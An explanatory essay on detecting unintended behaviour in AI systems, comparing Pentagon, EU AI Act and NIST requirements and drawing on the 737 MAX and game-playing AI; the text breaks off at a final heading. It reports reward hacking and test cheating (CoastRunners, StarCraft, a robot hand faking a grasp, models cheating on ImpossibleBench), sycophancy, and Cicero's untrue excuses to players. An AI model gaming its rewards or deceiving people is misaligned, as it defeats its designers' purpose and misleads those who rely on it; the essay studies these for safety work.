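# Detecting unintended behaviour in AI systems as a safety requirement

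## The requirement to detect unintended behaviour, and where it is written

Unintended behaviour in an AI system is behaviour that departs from what its designers specified, or from what they meant the specification to achieve. Detecting it means noticing such behaviour while the system is running. Armed forces, legislators and standards bodies now ask for this ability in their rules on AI, usually in the same sentence or list as the ability to stop a system. These are separate demands, although the wording often combines them.

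Suppose a small aircraft has a camera-based landing aid. A neural network trained on many thousands of pictures of airfields locates the runway in the camera image, and the autopilot steers towards it. One wet evening, the aid mistakes a straight stretch of lit motorway for a runway. Nothing in the computer has broken, and the aid outputs the wrong position in the usual format and at the usual rate.

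A *monitor* is a component or person that observes a running system and raises an alarm when a set criterion is met. Here it could be the pilot looking out of the window, or a small program that compares the reported runway with the aircraft's satellite position and a database of airfields. The program raises the alarm if the database holds no runway within several kilometres of the reported one. This is *detection*, which means noticing that something is wrong. *Diagnosis* means finding out what is wrong, and it may take weeks. In this case an engineer might conclude that the training pictures included too few wet roads at night. *Response* means acting on the alarm, and it has to happen before the diagnosis is finished. The autopilot stops using the aid's output, and the pilot climbs away to try again.

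The response aims at a *safe state*, a condition in which the system causes no unacceptable harm. The landing aid is in a safe state when it shows a warning flag and supplies no position. A safe state is harder to describe for the aircraft, because it cannot stop a hundred metres above the ground, and cutting all power would be one of the worst things the crew could do.

Monitors fail too. If the aid reports the motorway as a runway and no alarm sounds, that is a *miss*. If the aid finds a real runway that is too new to be in the database, and the monitoring program rejects it, the crew get a *false alarm* and abandon a good approach. After a few false alarms, they may stop paying attention to the alarm. The pilot had a switch for the landing aid throughout, but on the evening of the motorway it was useful only once someone or something had noticed a reason to press it.

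### The principle the Pentagon calls "governable"

The United States Department of Defense put both demands into one sentence, the last of its five ethical principles for AI, labelled "governable". The principles arose partly from a protest at Google. *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (Klare, 2019) recounts that some 4,000 employees petitioned the company to give up its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to identify suspected militants with AI. Defense Secretary Jim Mattis then asked the Defense Innovation Board, an independent advisory committee, to propose principles.

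The Board, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google's parent company, spent 15 months on the task. According to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the recommendation it published in October 2019, it heard from more than 100 experts, received almost 200 pages of public comment, and tested the principles in a classified "red team" session and a table-top exercise. Members unanimously approved the final text at a public meeting on 31 October, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). The Department adopted its own version on 24 February 2020, which the Associated Press reported the same day in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020).

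The "governable" sentence changed twice along the way.

| Version | What a system should detect and avoid | What calls for stopping it | Who or what stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board's draft, 2019 (from Klare) | unintended harm and disruption | unintended escalatory or other behaviour | on a plain reading, the AI systems themselves |
| Board's final text, October 2019 | unintended harm or disruption | unintended escalatory or other behaviour | "human or automated" |
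| Department's text, February 2020 | unintended consequences | unintended behaviour | left open |

According to Klare, the draft required AI systems to be able to detect and avoid harm and to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems" that behaved in unintended ways. Some members of the Board argued that this left too much to chance. Klare does not explain their worry, but the wording suggests it was that the draft gave the ability to switch off to the AI systems and did not mention a role for people. The amended text called for systems with the ability "for human or automated disengagement or deactivation", which either a person or an automatic device could carry out.

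Some campaigners had wanted more. The Arms Control Association, which published Klare's article, had urged the Board to keep every weapon under human control and to require autonomous systems to shut themselves off if they lose contact with their operators. The Board's wording allows both measures but doesn't require them.

The Department then removed the phrase "human or automated" and the reference to escalation. *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, the Department of Defense's announcement of the adopted text, calls for AI capabilities to have "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". It gives no reason for either change. Without those words, the adopted sentence is closer to the draft that troubled some of the Board's members than to the text they voted for. But it improves on the Board's text by making the Department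 responsible for building in this ability. It states that "The Department will design and engineer" such capabilities, whereas the Board wrote only that systems "should be" designed this way.

Both rounds of editing kept the verbs "detect and avoid" and changed only their object. "Harm or disruption" was already broad. In a footnote to the supporting document for its *AI Principles*, which sets out its reasoning, the Defense Innovation Board explained that harm could include harm to the Department's technical infrastructure, its communications, or its ability to conduct operations and make decisions. "Consequences" is broader still, because an unintended consequence can be harmless or even welcome. Read literally, the adopted text means that a system should detect and avoid those too. It is hard to believe anyone meant this, and an engineer building a monitor to meet the requirement would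 first have to decide which consequences count.

In every version, the first half of the sentence also differs from the second in that it requires detecting an effect in the world, while the second makes the system's behaviour the reason for stopping it. The landing aid's behaviour went wrong when it reported the motorway, but any harm would have come a minute later. A monitor that waited for harm or consequences would have met the first half of the principle and been useless for the second. A system can't be disengaged because of its behaviour unless that behaviour is noticed, so the second half implicitly requires detection too.

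### Why the Board asked for it

In the supporting document, the Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems will sometimes fail to do what their designers built them for, and that "they may fail in surprising ways". It was most concerned about safety-critical systems that work in the open world, where complex surroundings give a system many opportunities to go wrong. It wanted designers and users to catalogue each system's possible failures, with their type, scale and likely harm. Its examples were attacks by an adversary, influences the designers had left out of their model, a system's ability to modify itself, and failures that arise when people and machines work together.

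A catalogue helps with failures that someone has thought of, but the Board did not explain how a monitor should recognise surprising ones, which are by definition missing from it. The Board also said in the same document that, for predictive models that continually receive new data, there may be no "ground truth", meaning no independently known right answer to compare an output with.

The Board's next reason was that "humans cannot be 'in the loop' all the time", because of the scale of the interactions, the time they take and their cost. It added that people remain the responsible agents and keep a supervisory role. The Board was concerned about speed, particularly when one side's systems meet an adversary's. A political leader who wants to step back from a confrontation needs time to find a way out and communicate it, and automated systems could escalate faster than that.

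The Board borrowed a remedy from the stock market, where American regulators have installed "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices reach preset thresholds. A circuit breaker is about as simple as a monitor can be, because it compares one number with a fixed limit and responds without approval or diagnosis. The military counterparts that the Board suggested were limits on the type or amount of force a system may use, layers of authorisation, and the separation of AI systems in cyber operations from one another. These all restrict what a system can do, but only the circuit breaker detects anything. It works because a price is easy to measure and the limit is easy to state, whereas unintended behaviour seldom has a comparable number to monitor.

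The Board's most technical reason concerns a system's "domain of use", meaning the conditions its designers built it for. The Board argued that a system ought to be governable when it moves outside that domain, which requires some way to detect the move. AI systems "need to know when they do not know something", in the Board's words, and should also detect when they have left their domain. The Board said that the system should then "reach back" to a human operator for guidance in some cases and halt in others.

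A monitor can only notice a departure from a domain that somebody has defined. The Board therefore asks for "an explicit, well-defined domain of use" in its fourth principle, "reliable", but the supporting document says that defining one "can be incredibly difficult" for some learning systems. The document's passage on noticing a shift appears under a call for more research. The Board was stating a goal that it knew nobody could yet meet in general.

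It also limited the demand in a footnote, which says that noticing such a shift matters for high-risk purposes in less mature areas of application, and matters less where the risk is low and the technology is well tried. The adopted principle does not include this limit and covers all of the Department's AI capabilities, from weapons to office software.

The Board was more cautious about requiring the ability to stop an AI system than the ability to detect unintended behaviour. The principle calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system, but the Board deliberately did not require a guarantee that complete shutdown is always possible. Another footnote explains that the armed forces already use weapons without AI that nobody can turn off or call back after a certain point, and that a higher bar for AI systems "could constrain the Department". The Board also thought that worries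 about systems "learning and evolving to disobey commands" were "not unreasonable", and said that it had worded the principle with both considerations in mind.

The requirement to detect unintended behaviour applies equally to a system that can no longer be recalled. Detection can't lead to a shutdown in that case, but it can still lead to other responses, such as warning people nearby or holding back the next launch.

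In its shorter recommendation, the Defense Innovation Board called the analysis of unanticipated behaviour "key" when the armed forces consider whether to field a new technology. It pointed out that the problem is older than AI. People built bridges and buildings before civil engineering existed as a discipline, and many unforeseen accidents followed.

### The European Union, the American civilian framework and Microsoft

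The European Union's AI Act lists detecting unintended behaviour and stopping the system as separate requirements, which the Pentagon put in one sentence. The Act's rule on human oversight applies to "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes AI for hiring, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain products. Paragraph 4 of the rule, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what the people who oversee such a system must be able to do. Under point (a), they must be able to understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, with a view to "detecting and addressing anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance". Under point (e), they must be able to intervene, or to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

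A company that installed a stop button but gave overseers no way to see when to use it would satisfy point (e) of the European list and breach point (a). The Pentagon's sentence also covers both detecting unintended behaviour and switching the system off, but a hurried reader can take it as a rule about off switches. The European list is harder to misread this way because it puts the two requirements in separate points.

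The Act also assigns detection to people, whereas the American principle places the ability to detect in the AI capability itself. Article 14 requires the system's provider to make detection possible for "natural persons", "as appropriate and proportionate". It does not require these overseers to succeed, and point (b) of the same list warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

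The two terms also use different standards of comparison. Performance is "unexpected" if it surprises the person watching, whereas behaviour is "unintended" if it departs from what the designers wanted. A pilot new to the landing aid might be surprised by something it does by design, and a pilot used to one of its faults would not be surprised by that fault.

Two other articles extend monitoring beyond the person overseeing the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer (an organisation that uses a high-risk system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must monitor the system's operation on the basis of the provider's instructions. A deployer who has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and must suspend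 its use. Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, which gives whoever diagnoses a problem a record to examine.

Providers have the longest monitoring duty, because the European Commission's *Article 72* requires them to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform throughout the systems' lifetime, including, where relevant, how they interact with other AI systems. This can reveal problems that no single overseer could see. For example, a manufacturer that receives forty reports of false runways, all from wet evenings, can identify a pattern that an airline with one report could not, though too late to help the crew on the first of those evenings.

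The closest American civilian equivalent to the Pentagon's principle is in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, published in January 2023 for voluntary use. One of the outcomes it lists, Manage 2.4, is that an organisation has mechanisms, and people with assigned responsibilities, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are "inconsistent with intended use". Like the Pentagon's principle, this assumes without saying so that somebody has noticed the inconsistency. NIST covers detection separately in Measure 2.4, under which organisations monitor the behaviour of a system and its components in production.

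The framework adds "supersede" to the list of responses. Superseding a system means replacing it, for example with an older program or a person. This is often the only useful response when an aircraft is on its final approach.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which the trade magazine THE Journal described in September 2026, places duties on the models. A model must accept shutdown, and it must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Both duties concern what a model does once somebody has given an order or set a limit, and neither requires detecting unintended behaviour. A landing aid that fully complied with both would keep reporting the motorway until someone noticed.

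Detection does appear in other Microsoft documents. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft assesses its most advanced models for, among other things, "loss of control", an ability to undermine human control to the point where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model. This assesses what a model could do rather than monitoring what it is doing. Microsoft's *Responsible AI in 2026* comes closer to monitoring, saying that organisations need practical ways to "monitor how AI behaves in the real world".

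### What applies in December 2026

The European duties are law, but hardly any of this part of the law applies yet. It was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that the European Union adopted in June came into force a few days before that date and postponed it. Articles 14 and 26 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other European safety legislation already covers.

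Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Other operators could therefore run an unchanged system for years with no duty under Article 14 to enable anyone to detect its anomalies. A landing aid would instead come under European aviation safety law. The Act requires those who write the detailed aviation rules on AI safety components to take its high-risk requirements into account.

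Article 72 has not been postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk have been. For now, it therefore applies to almost no systems. The European Commission must publish guidance on the monitoring plans that providers have to draw up by 2 September 2027, three months before the first of the main duties begins.

Other parts of the Act do apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists the bans on certain practices, in force since February 2025, and the obligations on providers of general-purpose models, in force since August 2025. A new ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate images took effect on 2 December 2026. The closest of these to a duty of detection is the requirement that providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" track and report serious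 incidents, by which time the harm has usually happened.

None of this applies to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because the Act excludes them. For military systems in the United States, the 2020 principles are still the relevant text, though their standing is less clear than it was. They are departmental policy and have never been a statute. The web page that carries them now has a banner placing it in a "historical collection" whose information may be out of date, but the banner reflects how the website is organised more than the status of the policy.

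On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself, issued a strategy memorandum that neither repeals nor mentions the principles. Under "Responsible AI", it calls for models without ideological "tuning" and without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It orders the Department's chief AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum. It also states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", and sets up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements. The "governable" principle is not statutory, so the board could apparently waive a requirement to detect unintended behaviour if it rests on that principle alone.

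The memorandum's passage on "blockers" that the Department must eliminate concerns data sharing, permissions to operate, test and evaluation, contracting and hiring. Its remarks on responsible AI are in a separate passage, so it does not quite support the stronger reading in Defense One (2026), that the strategy counts responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers. But monitors need testing too, and pressure to shorten test and evaluation may harm detection more than any change in the definition of "responsible".

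The best evidence that the Department's ethical principles are still in force comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Its report *Artificial Intelligence*, dated 14 October 2026, nine months after the memorandum, describes Responsible AI as the approach that implements the principles. It treats the January strategy as the latest in a line of guidance that began with them.

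*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports from the same audit that 29 of the 64 efforts in the Department's 2022 plan for putting responsible AI into practice were incomplete in April 2026. The office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the council that should settle problems across the Department did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told the auditors that other work had come first, including guidance on generative AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026), which also draws on the audit, reports that officials acknowledged that weapons and other projects with AI do not always follow the guidelines closely.

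Morgan Dwyer anticipated the difficulty within weeks of the Board's vote, in *AI Principles and the Challenge of Implementation*, a commentary for the Washington research institute CSIS. Dwyer called the principles good overall, but noted that the same Board had earlier urged the Department to maximise speed in software development. The Department would therefore have to decide who may trade the principles against speed.

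## What counts as doing something the system was not designed to do

The Pentagon's principle does not define "unintended behavior", and the AI Act does not define "unexpected performance". Engineers who build dependable computers needed terms for much the same thing long before either text existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, provides a standard set. Its origins go back to a committee on terminology formed in 1980.

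### Faults, errors and failures

The definitions start from a system's *function*, which is what people intend it to do. A *specification* is a description of that function. A *failure* occurs when the service users receive departs from correct service. An *error* is a wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error.

In the landing aid, the fault is the gap in the network's training on wet roads at night. It lies dormant through every dry landing. On the wet evening, the motorway activates the fault and produces an error, in which the network's internal score for "runway" is high where it should be low. The failure occurs when the aid passes the wrong position to the autopilot. If a second camera's output had overridden the first's inside the aid, the error would have disappeared without causing a failure, as many errors do.

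The chain continues from one system to the next. Lecture slides from the University of Pisa's *Dependable and secure computing* course describe a broken sensor that reports that a spinning turbine has stopped. The control system sends more steam, and the turbine speeds up until a safety mechanism shuts it down. The sensor's failure is a fault for the control system. Whether an event is a fault or a failure therefore depends on where one draws the system's boundary. A monitor at an inner boundary can catch a problem before it crosses the outer one.

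Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against a system's function rather than its specification, which is the written description of that function. A system can therefore fail either by breaking its specification or by complying with one that did not describe the function adequately. In the latter case the fault is in the specification, where someone may have left something out, made an unwarranted assumption or mistyped. Such a failure may be recognisable only by its consequences, so Avižienis and colleagues accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable".

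### Four cases

A system may depart from a sound specification. The Boeing 737 MAX has two sensors that measure its angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing's requirements called for a warning on every aircraft when the two sensors disagreed. In a statement carried by ASDNews (2019), Boeing acknowledged that the display software "did not correctly meet" those requirements. The software linked the warning to an optional indicator, so the warning worked only for airlines that had bought the indicator. Comparing the software with the requirement could have revealed the discrepancy, but Boeing missed it in its own 2015 test.

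A system may also follow a faulty specification. Suppose the landing aid's specification requires it to report the nearest runway but doesn't exclude closed ones, so the aid guides an aircraft precisely to a runway that is closed for resurfacing. Comparing the aid's behaviour with its specification would not reveal the problem.

The system may also be working outside its operating domain, which the Defense Innovation Board called its "domain of use". If the designers built the aid for clear air and an airline uses it in snow, the specification does not cover its output. Leaving the domain is a reason for caution, even though the aid may still find the runway.

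Lastly, surprising behaviour can be correct. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI behaviour that researchers had not expected. One concerns Diplodocus, a program that Meta built to play a version of the board game Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, recalled a game in which the program, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland and so could not build new units. It later attacked back into its homeland and finished in a very strong position.

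The motorway landing could be any of the first three cases. It was a departure if the specification required the aid to work on wet nights, and it was outside the operating domain if the specification covered only dry ones. If the specification was to find "a long, straight, lit strip", the aid met it. The aircraft would be in the same danger in each case, and the crew never see the documents that distinguish them. An engineer has to determine afterwards which case it was to know what to repair, but a monitor can raise the alarm without making that distinction.

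### Unusual behaviour and harmful behaviour

One way to build a monitor without a good specification is to record what a system normally does and raise an alarm when it does something else. This detects statistical anomalies, which may or may not be harmful.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| **Unusual** | The landing aid reports a motorway as a runway. *The alarm is correct.* | A game-playing program makes a strong move that hardly any human would choose. *False alarm.* |
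| **Usual** | A warning is missing from most aircraft in a fleet. *Miss.* | The landing aid finds an ordinary runway. *No alarm, correctly.* |

More than 80 per cent of the 737 MAX fleet had a warning that did not work, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A detector that compared each aircraft with the rest would therefore have flagged the minority whose warning worked. Neither Boeing nor the regulator considered the warning critical to safety, but the staff concluded that it could have alerted a crew to a faulty sensor on the flight before the one that crashed.

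AI systems can fall into the same cell of the table. *Reward hacking* or *specification gaming* means meeting the literal terms of a task without achieving its purpose, for example by tampering with the program that marks the work. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) cites tests in which METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found reward hacking in 0.7 per cent of runs on a general set of tasks and in over 30 per cent of runs on research engineering tasks. A detector that learned normal behaviour from the engineering runs would classify cheating as normal.

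Lowering the threshold for "unusual" does not solve this, because it flags more harmless behaviour and still misses any harmful behaviour that is common.

### The 737 MAX flight-control function

The 737 MAX also shows how hard it can be to say whether a system has broken its specification. Boeing gave the aircraft larger engines, which changed how it handled at high angles of attack. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically lowers the nose when that angle is high. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in all.

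The FAA (2020), the American aviation regulator, described the mechanism in its review of the aircraft. MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor. On the Lion Air aircraft, an earlier repair had left a sensor miscalibrated. When the reading was falsely high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. The pilots could counter this with an electric trim switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later. Each command moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount, whatever its position, so the commands added up. MCAS activated more than 20 times in about the last six minutes of the Lion Air flight.

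Some engineers think MCAS correctly followed a faulty specification. Dewi Daniels, a software safety consultant, argued on a mailing list for safety specialists that there was no evidence that the software failed to meet its requirements. Daniels (2020) argues in *Correctness by Construction* that the requirements themselves "specified unsafe behaviour". *Software is infrastructure* (2025) likewise concludes that MCAS "performed as designed" and blames its design and integration.

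Staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, however, found that MCAS had broken two of Boeing's own design requirements. The system was required to have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and not to interfere with recovery from a dive. At a hearing, the chief engineer of Boeing's commercial aircraft division accepted that MCAS had put the aircraft into a dive that the crews could not recover from.

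Both accounts can be right, because specifications exist at different levels of detail. The software could meet the detailed requirements that programmers worked from and still violate the broader ones that described how MCAS should affect the aircraft. A monitor based on the detailed requirements would have raised no alarm on either flight. One based on the broader requirements would have had a violation to detect, but its builders would first have had to define "objectionable" in terms an instrument can measure.

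MCAS also activated in conditions Boeing had not intended. A 2014 Boeing presentation to an airline described it as inactive in normal operation and working only near a stall, when the wing is close to losing lift. The false reading activated it on aircraft that were nowhere near stalling. Because the software relied on a single sensor, it could not distinguish a false reading from an approaching stall.

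In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the miscalibrated sensor was an external fault, and the reliance on one sensor was a *vulnerability*, an internal fault that allows an external one to do harm. The Indonesian investigators' final report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, similarly listed as a contributing factor that the single-sensor design made MCAS "vulnerable to erroneous input". The FAA-approved redesign uses both sensors, permits one activation for each high-angle event and limits how far MCAS can move the stabiliser. Comparing the sensors detects the error before it can become a failure, without requiring anyone to decide which layer of the specification matters.

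### Reward gaming

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward. The reward is in effect the program's specification, and it often stands in for something harder to measure. Dharna and colleagues retell the best-known example, from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's points as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The program instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the program scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

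This is also a case where a system followed a faulty specification. The usual definition, as in *Countdown-Code* (2026), is that the program maximises its reward "without fulfilling the designer's true intent". The program may be working correctly by its own measure, since it learned only from the reward. A monitor that tracked only the score would have rated the boat's behaviour in the lagoon as excellent. To detect the problem, it would have needed to track something the score left out, such as the boat's progress round the course.

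Repairing the specification may only lead the system to exploit a different flaw. In experiments with the strategy game StarCraft II, researchers rewarded programs for damaging enemy units, some of which had shields that recharge. The programs let the shields recharge in order to damage them again. After the researchers closed this loophole, the programs found a way to break the simulator.

Putting a person in charge of the reward does not reliably help either. In another experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched video of a robot hand and judged which clips came closest to grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The judges knew what the designers intended, but they saw the hand from only one camera angle. The researchers fixed this problem by adding visual depth cues.

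Testers can avoid this difficulty by setting tasks that nobody could complete honestly. *Countdown-Code* describes ImpossibleBench, a test on which any pass is direct evidence of cheating, and on which leading models cheated in up to 76 per cent of cases on realistic variants. This works because the testers know in advance that the task is impossible, which someone monitoring real work seldom knows.

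### Move 37

In March 2016, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a five-game Go match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line from the edge. David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalled that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line, and that some thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo estimated that one human player in 10,000 would have chosen the move, according to IT Brew's *Where does AlphaGo go now* (2025).

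The designers could not tell either. Marc Lanctot, who watched at DeepMind's London office, told Dharna and colleagues that he and his coworkers spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be. DeepMind's head, Hassabis, recounts in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where it had to be for AlphaGo to win.

A monitor that flagged moves with odds of one in 10,000 would have flagged one of AlphaGo's best. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as improbable, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, and it helped him win. AlphaGo's reply, move 79, was a real mistake, but the program's estimate of its chances, which should have revealed the error, was wrong for eight moves. WGBH's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016) quotes Hassabis as saying that the estimate was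 around 70 per cent at move 79 and plunged only at move 87.

Even when the result is known, it can be unclear whether an unexpected action was a mistake. After AlphaGo won the fifth game, Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that one early move had "looked like a mistake, but could have been a creative and effective new move". Go is an easy case, because everyone agrees on what winning means and the result is known within hours.

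### Whose intention counts

A system usually has many designers, so what the company wrote down about its purpose is a better guide to what it was designed to do than what any one person had in mind. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX, approved MCAS. He told staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure that he had not known at the time that it used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly. Yet some of Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated unintended activation and judged it no worse than a single activation.

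A system's users have intentions too. Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had obtained the regulator's permission to leave it out of the manuals. Even a correct activation would have been unexpected to them. Users may also want something the designers meant to prevent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) counts sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, as a well-documented form of specification gaming, although users may enjoy being flattered.

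Deployers may prohibit uses that the designers allow. An airline, for example, might forbid its crews to use the landing aid at night even though the manufacturer allows it. If a crew does so anyway and the aid works perfectly, the crew has broken the airline's rule, but the aid has done what its designers intended.

The designers' intention is the most practical standard for detection, provided that it includes what they promised deployers and users. It exists before the system runs and is the same for every copy. The AI Act similarly requires deployers to monitor a system on the basis of the provider's instructions. General-purpose models complicate this standard because users set the tasks, and some developers now publish codes of conduct for how their models should behave.

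### Behaviour that nobody considered

A behaviour is best counted as unintended if the designers would have ruled it out had someone described it and its effects to them beforehand. AlphaGo's designers would have allowed move 37, because they wanted it to win. The CoastRunners researchers wanted the boat to finish the race, so they would have ruled out what it did in the lagoon. This test is better than asking whether anyone had thought of the behaviour, which would make move 37 unintended, or whether the designers had already ruled it out, which would exclude anything they had not thought of.

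The answer is less clear for Cicero, Meta's program for the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Its designers made its messages match its plans so that it would generally not lie about them. According to Zijlstra's account in *AI Finds A Way*, when Cicero was about to betray an ally, a second filter rejected the honest messages as bad strategy, so Cicero sent nothing. It often opened the next round of talks by apologising for not having seen the other player's message in time. Players often accepted this excuse, which was untrue but did not misstate a plan.

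Whether the white lie was unintended depends on why the designers wanted matching messages, which the rule itself does not specify. Zijlstra gives a strategic reason, that a player who lies frequently loses the trust of others. If that was the designers' reason, a white lie that preserves trust serves their purpose well, but if they wanted an honest program, the lie defeats their purpose.

The 737 MAX shows a weakness in the test. Boeing's staff considered repeated activation of MCAS, the flight-control software, beforehand and accepted it because they misjudged its effects. They would answer differently if asked again after the crashes, but hindsight and legal liability would influence that answer.

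### A working definition

Unintended behaviour is behaviour that violates any layer of a system's specification, or that complies with the specification but defeats a purpose the designers wrote it to serve. A monitor can detect a violation by comparing behaviour with the text of the specification. To detect a defeated purpose, it needs other evidence, such as a second sensor's readings, a racing boat's position on the course, or the judgement of a person who knows what the system is for.

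Under this definition, behaviour that is rare, surprising or outside the operating domain deserves a closer look, but none of these features proves by itself that the behaviour is unintended. Unintended behaviour also need not be harmful, since the boat in the lagoon hurt nobody. A system that does harm because its designers wanted it to is behaving as intended, and stopping it is a matter for law and policy.

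The definition does not specify how far behaviour must depart from what the designers intended before it counts. A landing aid that places the runway half a metre to the left is wrong, but no crew would want an alarm for it. The definition also does not specify who decides when designers disagree about a purpose or never recorded one, or how soon anyone must be able to decide. DeepMind's staff could wait a hundred moves to learn whether move 37 was a mistake, but a crew descending towards a motorway has about a minute.

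## Why detection is required whoever or whatever does the stopping

If nobody and nothing notices the motorway within that minute, it makes no difference who can switch the landing aid off. The general argument for requiring detection has four steps:

1. Testing before use cannot rule out every serious failure.
2. A response meant for failures needs a signal that one has occurred.
3. This is true whether a person, an automatic device or the system itself responds.
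4. A response to failures therefore cannot avert harm more often than someone or something detects the failure in time.

The claim about testing is the least obvious of these, and it rests on statistics.

### What testing can show

The best-known reliability target in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this is less extreme than it sounds. A system that only just met the target would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an airliner has many critical systems. They also consider it unreasonable that the target exempts software faults.

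In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to confirm by testing that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for about ten billion hours on average before it fails, so a tester with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the wait would be 114 years. A single failure is too little data for a confident estimate, so a proper test would take even longer.

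Passing a test gives little assurance that a program will run without failing for much longer than the test lasted. Suppose a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and the tester has no other reason to trust or distrust it. Littlewood and Strigini show that the probability that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 and about a 9 per cent chance of lasting another 10,000. To establish an even chance of lasting another billion hours, the tester needs a billion hours without failure. A tester who already had strong grounds for confidence could conclude more, but nearly all of the confidence would come from those grounds rather than the test.

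One way developers have tried to get round this is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this with an experimental program whose failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent as testers removed faults. Even if the trend had continued perfectly, the testers would have had to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last would have taken about 340,000 years.

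Another idea is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and combine their outputs by vote. If the versions failed independently, three mediocre ones could make a highly reliable system. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Butler and Finelli describe, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for everybody. A developer's good record doesn't help much either. For someone starting with no opinion of the developer, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives about 92 per cent confidence that an eleventh product will succeed if all ten earlier ones did.

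Slow systems that testers can run quickly are an exception. If a system receives one input a day and each test lasts a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 months by the NASA calculation. Someone must still check whether each answer was right, which may take much longer than a tenth of a second. The exception would not help the makers of the landing aid, which processes several images a second.

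These results concern failure rates below about one in ten million hours. Where one failure in 10,000 hours is tolerable, testers can gather useful evidence by running a few copies of the system for about a year. Many learned components fail much more often than that, so testing finds failures easily. The statistics then matter for the claim that no serious failure remains after the developers have fixed the ones they found.

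All the calculations also assume that the tests resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that nobody knows how to apply a reliability figure from one environment to another. Ten thousand hours of landings on dry runways would reveal almost nothing about landings on wet runways at night. For AI systems in the open world, the difference between tests and real use is probably a greater obstacle than the length of the tests.

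### Why every response needs a signal

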